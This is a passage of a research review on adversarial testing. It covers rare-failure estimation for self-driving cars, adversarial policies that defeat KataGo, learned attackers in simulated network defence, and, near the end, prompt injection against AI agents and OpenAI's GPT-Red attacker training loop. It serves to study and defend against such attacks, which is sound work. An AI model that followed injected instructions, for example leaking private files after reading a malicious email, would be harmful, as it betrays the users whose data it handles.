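| A pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1/100 | 50 | 0.05% |

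The car crashes in 6.8 percent of the attacker's episodes, but the weighted estimate is 0.07 percent, which is the true rate. The car would crash an average of 0.7 times in 1,000 natural episodes, and about half of tests of that length would contain no crash.

The attacker can safely ignore ordinary traffic, because the car never crashes there. But if it also gives pedestrians zero probability, weighting cannot correct for their absence. All 1,000 episodes are then cut-ins with a weight of 1/100, about 20 end in a crash, and the estimate is 0.02 percent. This estimate is wrong, and running more episodes makes it look more precise without correcting it.

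A very small probability is almost as bad. If the attacker produces a pedestrian once in 10,000 episodes, the weight is 10. About 95 percent of 1,000-episode tests will contain no pedestrian crash and give an estimate of roughly 0.02 percent. In the rest, a single pedestrian crash adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is 14 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but in nearly every test it is too low.

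Search methods make this mistake in practice. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a sampler kept moving toward the failures it had found and missed one of the three failure regions, which biased its estimate. The paper proposes sampling from a distribution that puts more probability far from the known failures. But spreading samples out can waste them, and *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates this with a sampler that puts many of its draws in the gap between two failure regions.

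### Searching with the failures of weaker defenders

A good defender fails too rarely for an attacker to learn where to look for failures. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, one simulated humanoid robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore trained a network on failures recorded earlier in the defender's training, when it was weaker. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting state and the stage of training. Its predictions for the final defender can be far too high and still be useful, as long as they rank the starting states correctly.

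The attacker draws a batch of natural starting states, runs the defender from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the defender fails. The researchers tested this attacker on the humanoid and on a simulated car that fails when it hits a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five defenders per task.

| Task | Random testing | Attacker |
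|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average, while the attacker took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting states that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoids. That humanoid had learned to handle those starting states but still fell from others, so a defender can pass a retest on its old failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

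The same network can guide an estimate of the failure rate. The attacker samples each starting state in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted risk, then weights the results. The researchers checked the estimates against 5 million random episodes on the driving task and 20 million on the humanoid. On the humanoid, the attacker needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. On the driving task, the attacker needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random sampling.

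Uesato and colleagues argue that these results also show good coverage, because neglecting a group of failures would have made the weighted estimates erratic. This argument holds for common kinds of failure. But 20 million episodes contain only about 180 falls for a typical humanoid in the study, so a kind that makes up half a percent of falls would appear about once. Neither the attacker's estimate nor the check would reveal much about it.

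The method also assumes that the final defender fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. If late training introduces a new weakness, the network's training data contains no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the attacker, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### More crashes and a worse estimate

In traffic, an attacker has to choose when to act as well as where to start, and at most moments nothing it does could cause a crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) deletes those moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. An attacker trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

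To estimate crash rates, the researchers trained a different attacker and rewarded it for making the weighted estimate less variable. The surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. The weights in the estimate are calculated from these probabilities.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in 0.32 percent of 3.15 million tests with the attacker. In 234 million tests with natural traffic, it crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests. After weighting, the two rates agreed within measurement error, both overall and for each type of crash. Reaching the same fixed precision took 190 million natural tests but an average of 91,000 tests with the attacker, about 2,100 times fewer. The natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, so a type that accounts for one crash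 in fifty could easily be missing from them.

Feng and colleagues also trained the attacker on episodes it generated itself, which is how most attackers in co-training learn. The raw crash rate rose considerably during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. An attacker's success rate can therefore rise while it covers naturally occurring failures less well. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a policy that stayed fixed as the attacker learned.

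They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed simulated traffic into its software. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Testing with natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, so these estimates have no independent check.

### Why the likeliest failure keeps coming back

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes an attacker that controls the simulated environment and receives a reward based on how likely its actions are and whether the system fails. In the usual version, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, and an episode without a failure ends with a large penalty, which is smaller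 the closer the system came to failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure gets the highest possible total reward.

That sequence may belong to an uncommon type of failure. Suppose one type of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of 2 in a billion, while another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. The second type is 500 times as common, but the attacker gets the most reward for the first. Once it has found that crash, it gains nothing by looking for another.

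Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran the method on two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it found, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. When they added a bonus for unfamiliar trajectories, it found 15 failures of that type, 4 in which a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car got too close to the first. In another experiment, they counted a crash only if the car had broken formal driving rules. This steered the search away from crashes that no driver could have prevented, which are useless for training.

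Repetition is also a problem with commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planner while another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck. The attacker added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers compared adaptive stress testing against random errors and against a diffusion sampler, which tries to reproduce the whole range of failures.

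| Method | Test runs | Collision rate | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampler | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing was very efficient, but its collisions closely resembled one another and required errors that were much less likely. The diffusion sampler's collisions were more varied, and the errors behind them were about as likely as random ones. However, it produced only nine collisions, which is a small sample for judging variety, and the truck could not have avoided four of them by braking.

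Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so Warner and colleagues had no independent list of failures to compare with either method's. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent. Finding out what an attacker has missed takes more testing as the defender becomes more reliable.

### Sampling the whole distribution of failures

Other methods are designed to generate each failure as often as it occurs among natural failures. If the defender fails in episode x, the target probability of x is p(x) divided by the total probability of failure; otherwise it is zero.

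This distribution can be computed exactly when there are few enough states. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) calculates the probability of failure from every state by working backwards. Suppose another driver keeps going with probability 0.9, after which the chance of a crash is 0.1 percent, or brakes with probability 0.1, after which it is 5 percent. The overall chance of a crash is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 percent. Braking contributes 0.5 of that 0.59, or about 85 percent. An attacker that brakes 85 percent of the time in this state, and follows the same rule in later states, generates crashes in their natural proportions. The number of states grows too quickly for this to work in complicated traffic unless the designer can split the scene into smaller parts.

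Markov chain samplers avoid listing the states. A simple one starts from an episode in which the defender fails, changes it slightly and runs it again. It rejects the change if the defender no longer fails. Otherwise, it always accepts a more likely episode and accepts a less likely one with probability p(new)/p(old). The chain may never cross between two failure regions separated by a wide safe area. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) therefore runs several chains and uses the simulator's gradients to guide their moves. This covered more of the space than methods without access to the simulator's internals, but many simulators do not provide gradients.

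A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, first train such a model on ordinary disturbances. They then run the defender against the model's samples, measure how close each came to causing a failure, retrain the model on the closest ones and repeat.

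To see what each method missed, they collected 1,000 true failures per task by random sampling. Each true failure has a neighbourhood that extends to the fifth-nearest other true failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one of the method's samples. The table compares the diffusion sampler with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits simple bell-shaped distributions to the most dangerous samples.

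| Task and method | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Moon lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Moon lander, cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| F-16 autopilot, diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 autopilot, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 autopilot, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, the attacker with the highest failure rate reached almost none of the true failures. The check took 2 billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, while each search method was limited to 100,000 simulations. Random sampling with the same limit would have found 0.06 lander failures on average.

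An attacker can have low coverage without missing a failure region. Delecki and colleagues found two clusters of failures on the lander but one on the F-16, so on the F-16 adaptive stress testing must have concentrated on a tiny part of a single cluster. An attacker can also miss a region and still have high coverage, because the measure weights failures by how often they occur. Missing a region that contains 1 percent of failures lowers coverage by only about one percentage point. If a region contains 0.1 percent of failures, there is a 37 percent chance that a list of 1,000 true failures includes none from it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same measures for driving, so the same limits apply.

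All these checks measure failures in a simulator, and simulated failures often don't occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions. It favours realistic situations and spreads the tests over different kinds of failure. In driving, object handling and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

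### Retraining the defender on the failures

The studies above find failures or estimate their frequency without training the defender on them. Feng and colleagues leave training to future work. Studies that retrain the defender usually check it on recorded traffic, which gives an estimate of its crash rate that does not depend on the attacker.

In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) search for conditions under which a system breaks a formal rule, a method called falsification. They write the rule in temporal logic, which can express requirements about time, such as "the car never hits the vehicle ahead and never drives backwards". A robustness score measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. If the rule is that the gap to the vehicle ahead must always stay above zero, the score is the smallest gap during the run. A run with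 a smallest gap of 1 metre is therefore closer to failure than one with 8 metres, although both are safe. When a rule joins two requirements with "and", its score is the lower of their two scores.

Their attacker uses the cross-entropy method to find behaviour by the vehicle ahead that gives low scores, and the defender then trains on it. The researchers trained ten defenders per method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios from recorded motorway traffic. The table gives average collision rates.

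| Training | Braking assistant | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Learned attacker of the 2017 kind | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned attacker's reward, which they say favours situations where the defender scores badly, whether or not they are dangerous. That may be true of the cruise control, which also loses points for driving too slowly. But the braking assistant loses points only for collisions and reversing, so its attacker was already rewarded for the right failures. A more likely explanation for the braking assistant is that the learned attacker received no reward for near misses, while the robustness score measured how close the falsifier was to causing a failure. Wang and colleagues did not test the finished defenders against new attackers, saying the defenders would inevitably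 score badly.

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses more complicated traffic, with 400 recorded scenes for training and 100 for testing. In each scene, a model of human driving generates 32 possible paths for one other vehicle. The attacker multiplies each path's natural probability by its estimated chance of hitting the defender, and picks the path with the highest result. It estimates the chance of a collision from the defender's last five runs in that scene. This takes about 3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 for an earlier method with a similar success rate, so the attacker can keep adapting during training. *CAT* compares its defender with others, including one trained on fixed-rule attacks and one trained on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded driver.

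| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Adapting attacks | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

Adapting the attacks to the current defender clearly worked better than preparing them in advance. The advantage over rule-based attacks in crash rates was only about two percentage points, similar to the variation between runs. The larger benefit was that the defender still completed most of its route, while rule-based attacks made it overcautious. The new attacks come from the same method as the training attacks, so they don't show how the defender would handle a different kind of attacker. The comparison also didn't include a defender trained on randomly chosen paths from the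 same 32 candidates.

More recent work tries to make the failures more useful for training. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses a diffusion sampler's failures to build a planner that avoids collisions. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, criticize attackers that only maximize collisions, because many of the resulting crashes are unavoidable. They train their attacker to favor dangerous scenes that a rule-based expert driver can survive, then select scenes by predicting how well the current defender will do. This reduced training steps by up to 40.6 percent and lowered collision rates in both normal and adversarial traffic. The expert plays much the same role as the second learner in PAIRED, so its weaknesses can also keep solvable scenes out of the training data.

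## Trained defenders facing new attackers in Go and network defence

*CAT* tested its driving policy with attacks from the same method used to train it, so the policy may have learned to resist that method and little else. Some of the robot studies used a harder test, in which a new attacker is trained against the frozen defender. The new attacker adapts to the finished defender's weaknesses, whereas the old one adapted to an earlier version.

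Researchers have run this test most thoroughly on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Go should be a favourable case for the defender because KataGo plays far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. The aim of the game is also to beat a hostile opponent, so becoming harder to attack need not conflict with playing well.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

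Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's predictions with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and recent versions are already superhuman at 64 visits.

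In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's weights. They started against weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones as their win rates rose.

The first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass, by inducing KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13 percent as much training as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early and ran the attack method again. The second attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, using what became known as the cyclic attack.

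In a cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, which is easy even for an amateur, but it leaves the group alone until the attacker captures the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo still predicts victory many moves after its position has become hopeless.

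The cyclic attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at 10 million visits. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing Go well. It also won some games against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the same strategy to beat several of these programs consistently.

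### Adding attack positions to self-play

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding the attack to the training data. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's games against itself started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

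In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against these networks. The table also includes earlier results from Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with the defender's. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
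|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo plays as if it can capture a stone back, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. This saves attacking stones that had looked lost. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the forbidden moves. The attack works less well when KataGo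 searches more.

Tseng and colleagues found this exploit by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Partway through training, the attacker was dragging out 59 percent of games to the move limit, where it could score a win in positions it would have lost in a complete game. They stopped this behaviour by counting these games as heavy losses for the attacker.

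In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero (no wins in 200 games), and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which made KataGo form a larger, oblong ring and won 56 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Tests against the first two attackers alone would not have revealed this weakness.

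### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Wu's defence relied on people to choose the positions. Tseng and colleagues' second defence automated the process over nine rounds of training. In each round, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

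Each new defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in the training data. The training therefore avoided the forgetting and cycling that can occur when a defender trains only against its latest opponent. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that this resistance did not extend to new attackers.

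Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender against three attackers it had never faced. One was the ninth-round attacker, which continued the training of the previous eight. The other two started from versions of the original 2022 attacker and had no access to the defenders from the intermediate rounds. All three learned cyclic attacks.

| Attacker's starting point | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
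|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| Early version of the original attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Finished original attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the last two attackers, the defender would have looked fairly secure at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker found much stronger attacks that those two missed, so the search error ε would have been at least 54 percentage points. A flat training curve is also weak evidence that no attack exists, because an attacker's progress is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high search.

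Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the defenders took 282. Attacker training was so slow that in three of the later rounds, Tseng and colleagues stopped it before the attacker had faced defenders using more than 16 or 32 visits. They question whether training against such weak attackers helped the next defender much.

The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66 percent of games against the final defender when each used 4,096 visits.

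### A different network architecture

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly compare distant parts of the board.

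The new transformer program trained only on games against itself, for 563 GPU-days. The researchers estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo and was too weak to beat amateurs, won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits.

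The convolutional design is therefore not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. They could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also note that ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer networks, was more robust to a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. None of their attacks used the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

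### Missing positions and thinly sampled ones

The gift attack seems to exploit a weakness that training had never targeted. Wu's hand-written positions came from cyclic attacks, and when he checked older KataGo networks, they misjudged the gift positions too, so the weakness had existed for some time before an attacker found it. Adding examples stopped that attacker, but Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift attacker against the May 2024 network, so other versions of the exploit may still work.

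The cyclic attack is different, because KataGo kept losing to it after practising it, even when the practice was frequent. In the nine-round defence, 18 percent of games were against a cyclic attacker, and new cyclic attacks still worked. Too little practice may have contributed to the losses after Wu's initial training, which started only 0.08 percent of self-play games, or one in 1,250, from a cyclic position, while an attacker can aim for such a position in every game.

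A more likely explanation is that the training data had too little variety within the cyclic family. The nine attackers built inner groups of different sizes and shapes, and some enclosed the ring in a different order. A person can beat all of them with the same reply, but training KataGo against one version did not reliably help it against another. In the nine-round defence, each defender trained on many games against a few versions of the attack, so its data had many examples of some versions and hardly any of others.

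This makes it hard to say how many failure regions there are. A person would group the cyclic attacks into one region because they all exploit the same mistake, but repairing KataGo against one of them often left others working. In May 2024, the older cyclic attacker won 3 percent of games at 4,096 visits, while the new one won 75 percent. If attacks belong to the same region only when the same repair stops them, KataGo has several cyclic failure regions, and nobody knows how many remain.

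The evidence does not fully separate the effect of having few attack games from the effect of having too little variety among them. The nine-round defence had a much higher share of attack games than Wu's, but its retraining was far shorter. Separating the two effects would require training several copies of KataGo on the same number of cyclic games, but with a different number of ring shapes for each copy.

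### Learned attackers in simulated networks

Researchers also train defenders for computer networks, usually in simulators. The attacker breaks into machines one step at a time, while the defender reads alerts and can isolate machines or shut them down. The attackers used in training often follow fixed scripts, so the defender may overfit to them.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, trained defenders against three simple attackers. One picked its next step at random, a breadth-first attacker tried all the nearby steps before going deeper into the network, and a depth-first attacker followed one path as far as it could. Separately, they used reinforcement learning to train a fourth attacker to reach valuable data in as few steps as possible. This attacker had never played against the defenders.

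All the defenders did markedly worse against the learned attacker, although the paper shows the size of the drop only in plots. The learned attacker also reached more of its goals than any of the simple ones, while the defenders completely blocked the breadth-first attacker. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the learned attacker does better because it prefers to exploit software vulnerabilities, a route that takes less time and gives the defender fewer steps to observe. The simple attackers used the different routes about equally often, so the defenders had probably met this route in training, but not an attacker that concentrated on it and moved so quickly.

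Narrow training can't explain the whole drop, however. The score also fell for one defender that had not trained against any attacker, a hand-written rule that responds as soon as it receives an alert. The learned attacker may simply be harder to stop. Nyberg and colleagues propose adding it to the training pool, which would show how much a defender can improve by training against it.

False alerts also made the tests difficult for the defenders. In each time step, every observable attack step had a 1 percent chance of producing a false alert, which meant about three per time step. Even against the simple attackers, false alerts raised the best defender's average cost from about 6,100 to 60,400, compared with about 81,000 with no defender.

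### Attackers with new actions

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers directly against frozen defenders. They used CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network in which the attacker tries to disrupt an important server. Its two standard attackers follow fixed strategies. One takes the most direct route to the server, and the other takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

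The researchers tested two strong defenders: CardiffUni, which won the original competition, and KEEP, a more recent design that handles networks of different shapes. In some tests, they also gave the attackers two new abilities. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other is a stealthier break-in that the defender detects 10 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

An attacker may need many steps to reach the important server, and the simulator's standard reward gives it little guidance on the way. Potteiger and colleagues therefore designed a reward that also credits intermediate stages, such as moving from an employee's computer to a company server. The table shows the average share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the important server.

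| Defender and attacker's abilities | Fixed attackers | Learned, standard reward | Learned, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni, original abilities | 0% | 3% | 66% |
| CardiffUni, flooding added | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| CardiffUni, stealth added | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| CardiffUni, both added | 0% | 24% | 67% |
| KEEP, original abilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP, flooding added | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| KEEP, stealth added | 0% | 14% | 71% |
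| KEEP, both added | 0% | 15% | 63% |

The first row is the most striking. A learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted the server 66 percent of the time against CardiffUni, a defender that the fixed attackers could never beat. An attacker trained with the standard reward did so only 3 percent of the time, so researchers who used that reward would have greatly overestimated CardiffUni's security. KEEP resisted all the attackers until they gained new abilities. That is less surprising, because its training had contained no examples of those abilities.

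Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP on a mixture of the learned attacker and the two fixed ones. The learned attacker's success rate fell from 71 to 8 percent when it had stealth, and to zero when it had flooding or both abilities. KEEP did only slightly worse against the fixed attackers. This shows that KEEP can learn to resist a known attacker, but they did not train a new attacker against the retrained version. KataGo's defenders also nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against.

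### Training against several kinds of attacker

If narrow training is the problem, a wider mix of attackers should help. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025), in *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, tested this with two types of learned attacker. A ransomware attacker tried to take over at least 80 percent of a network, while a targeted attacker tried to get data from one valuable machine. Two defenders each trained against a single type. Two others trained against both types, chosen at random, and one of these defenders had a separate sub-policy for each type.

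Defenders trained against both types did better on average, although they had played only about half as many games against each. But they still lost most of their games. The best win rate against the ransomware attacker was 31 percent, and no defender won more than 4.6 percent of games against the targeted one. Averaged over both types, the best defender won 17.6 percent. Galinkin and colleagues partly attribute the low win rates to the simulated alert system, which detected only 60 percent of attacks. They describe the result as robust across attacker types, but it is stronger evidence that training against varied attackers helps than that these defenders are robust.

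In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) used a simpler game in which two players secretly compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Each player earns a point for every time step it is in control, and loses points when it checks who has control or tries to take the resource back. The researchers compared a defender trained against five scripted attackers one after another with defenders trained against a mixture of the five. They then tested the defenders on seven variants of these attackers with different timings.

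| Defender's training | Average reward, training attackers | Average reward, new variants |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Equal mixture | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Mixture weighted by control, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Mixture weighted by control, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The weighted mixtures were meant to emphasize attackers that often kept the defender from controlling the resource for the target share of the game. The 50 percent target gave the best results in both tests. The 70 percent target did better than the equal mixture against the training attackers but worse against the new variants, so emphasizing difficult attackers can also make a defender less general.

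Even the best defender handled some timings much better than others. Three of the five training attackers used a timing setting of 4 steps. Against a new attacker that acted every 8 steps, the best defender scored 45.9, but against one that acted every 6 steps it scored only 29.6. Cadet and colleagues suggest that multiples of the training interval are easier because they resemble the timing used in training. All seven variants were scripted, and nobody trained an attacker to find the timing that would most reduce the trained defender's score.

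### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

A defence that doesn't stop every attack can still be useful if attacks take so much effort that most attackers may give up or choose another target. Tseng and colleagues found that their defences increased the compute needed to attack KataGo. The original attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97 percent of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337 GPU-days to train, including the training of all the earlier attackers it built on, and won only 59 percent of games against the final defender at the same level of search.

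This protection depended on KataGo searching a lot. After about 500 GPU-days of training, one of the new attackers won more than 60 percent of games against the final defender at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat undefended KataGo.

Attackers can also build on earlier work. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from an existing cyclic attacker and needed only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train that network. Once someone has found an attack, using it can take almost no resources, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks without any training compute. The effort that matters is therefore often that of copying or adapting a known attack, which may be far less than the effort of inventing one.

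Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, since they can succeed with a small fraction of the compute used to train the defender. But most of that compute went into learning to play Go well, which the defender's owner would have paid for anyway. The comparison looks much better for the defender when only the extra compute for defence is counted. In the nine rounds, training the defender to resist a known attacker took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while training the next attacker took between 238 and 1,195. An owner who sees an attack and can retrain quickly may therefore keep up, as long as the first few losses are tolerable. Tseng and colleagues suggest going further, with defences that update while an attacker is still searching for an exploit.

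In network defence, the number of attempts may matter more than the price of computing. Potteiger and colleagues' attackers trained for about 1.25 million simulated time steps against a frozen defender. An intruder in a real network would need a copy of the defender to practise for that long without setting off alarms. Limiting access to the defender should therefore make this kind of attack harder. It would not have stopped Nyberg and colleagues' attacker, which learned a fast and quiet route through the simulated network without practising against the defenders.

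Making attacks take more effort helps most when they are hard to reuse and the owner of the defended system can recover from a failure. A Go program can lose a few games while its developer prepares a fix, but a fix may come too late for a network if the first successful attack steals data that its owner cannot get back.

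## Attackers in the training of released AI models

A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, the user writes this text to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, someone else plants it in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

Indirect injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent that reads a malicious email may send private files to a stranger, and patching the agent afterwards won't recover the files. Developers therefore want to make models resistant to such attacks before releasing them. A common method is to reward a model for resisting attacks collected from human testers, other language models or real use. OpenAI argues that these collections are too small, so a model soon overfits to the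 attacks in them. The company built GPT-Red to supply a larger and more varied set of attacks.

### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defender models. Each round has six steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete files or leak private data.
2. GPT-Red sees a few details, usually the user's latest message and the text it may change. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft.
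3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack into the defender's run, and the defender continues from that point.
5. Judges score both sides. GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
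6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates both models.

Revising drafts makes the attacker considerably stronger. OpenAI gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of tries against a defender, and it succeeded more often when it could use each failure to revise the next try than when every try was independent. The gap grew with the number of tries.

OpenAI discards the defender's responses to the drafts and trains it only on its response to the final attack. If GPT-Red tests 30 drafts before it submits one, the defender gets one training example, from an attack that is usually better than most of the drafts. This reduces a problem in AdvGRPO, where neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything from weak attacks.

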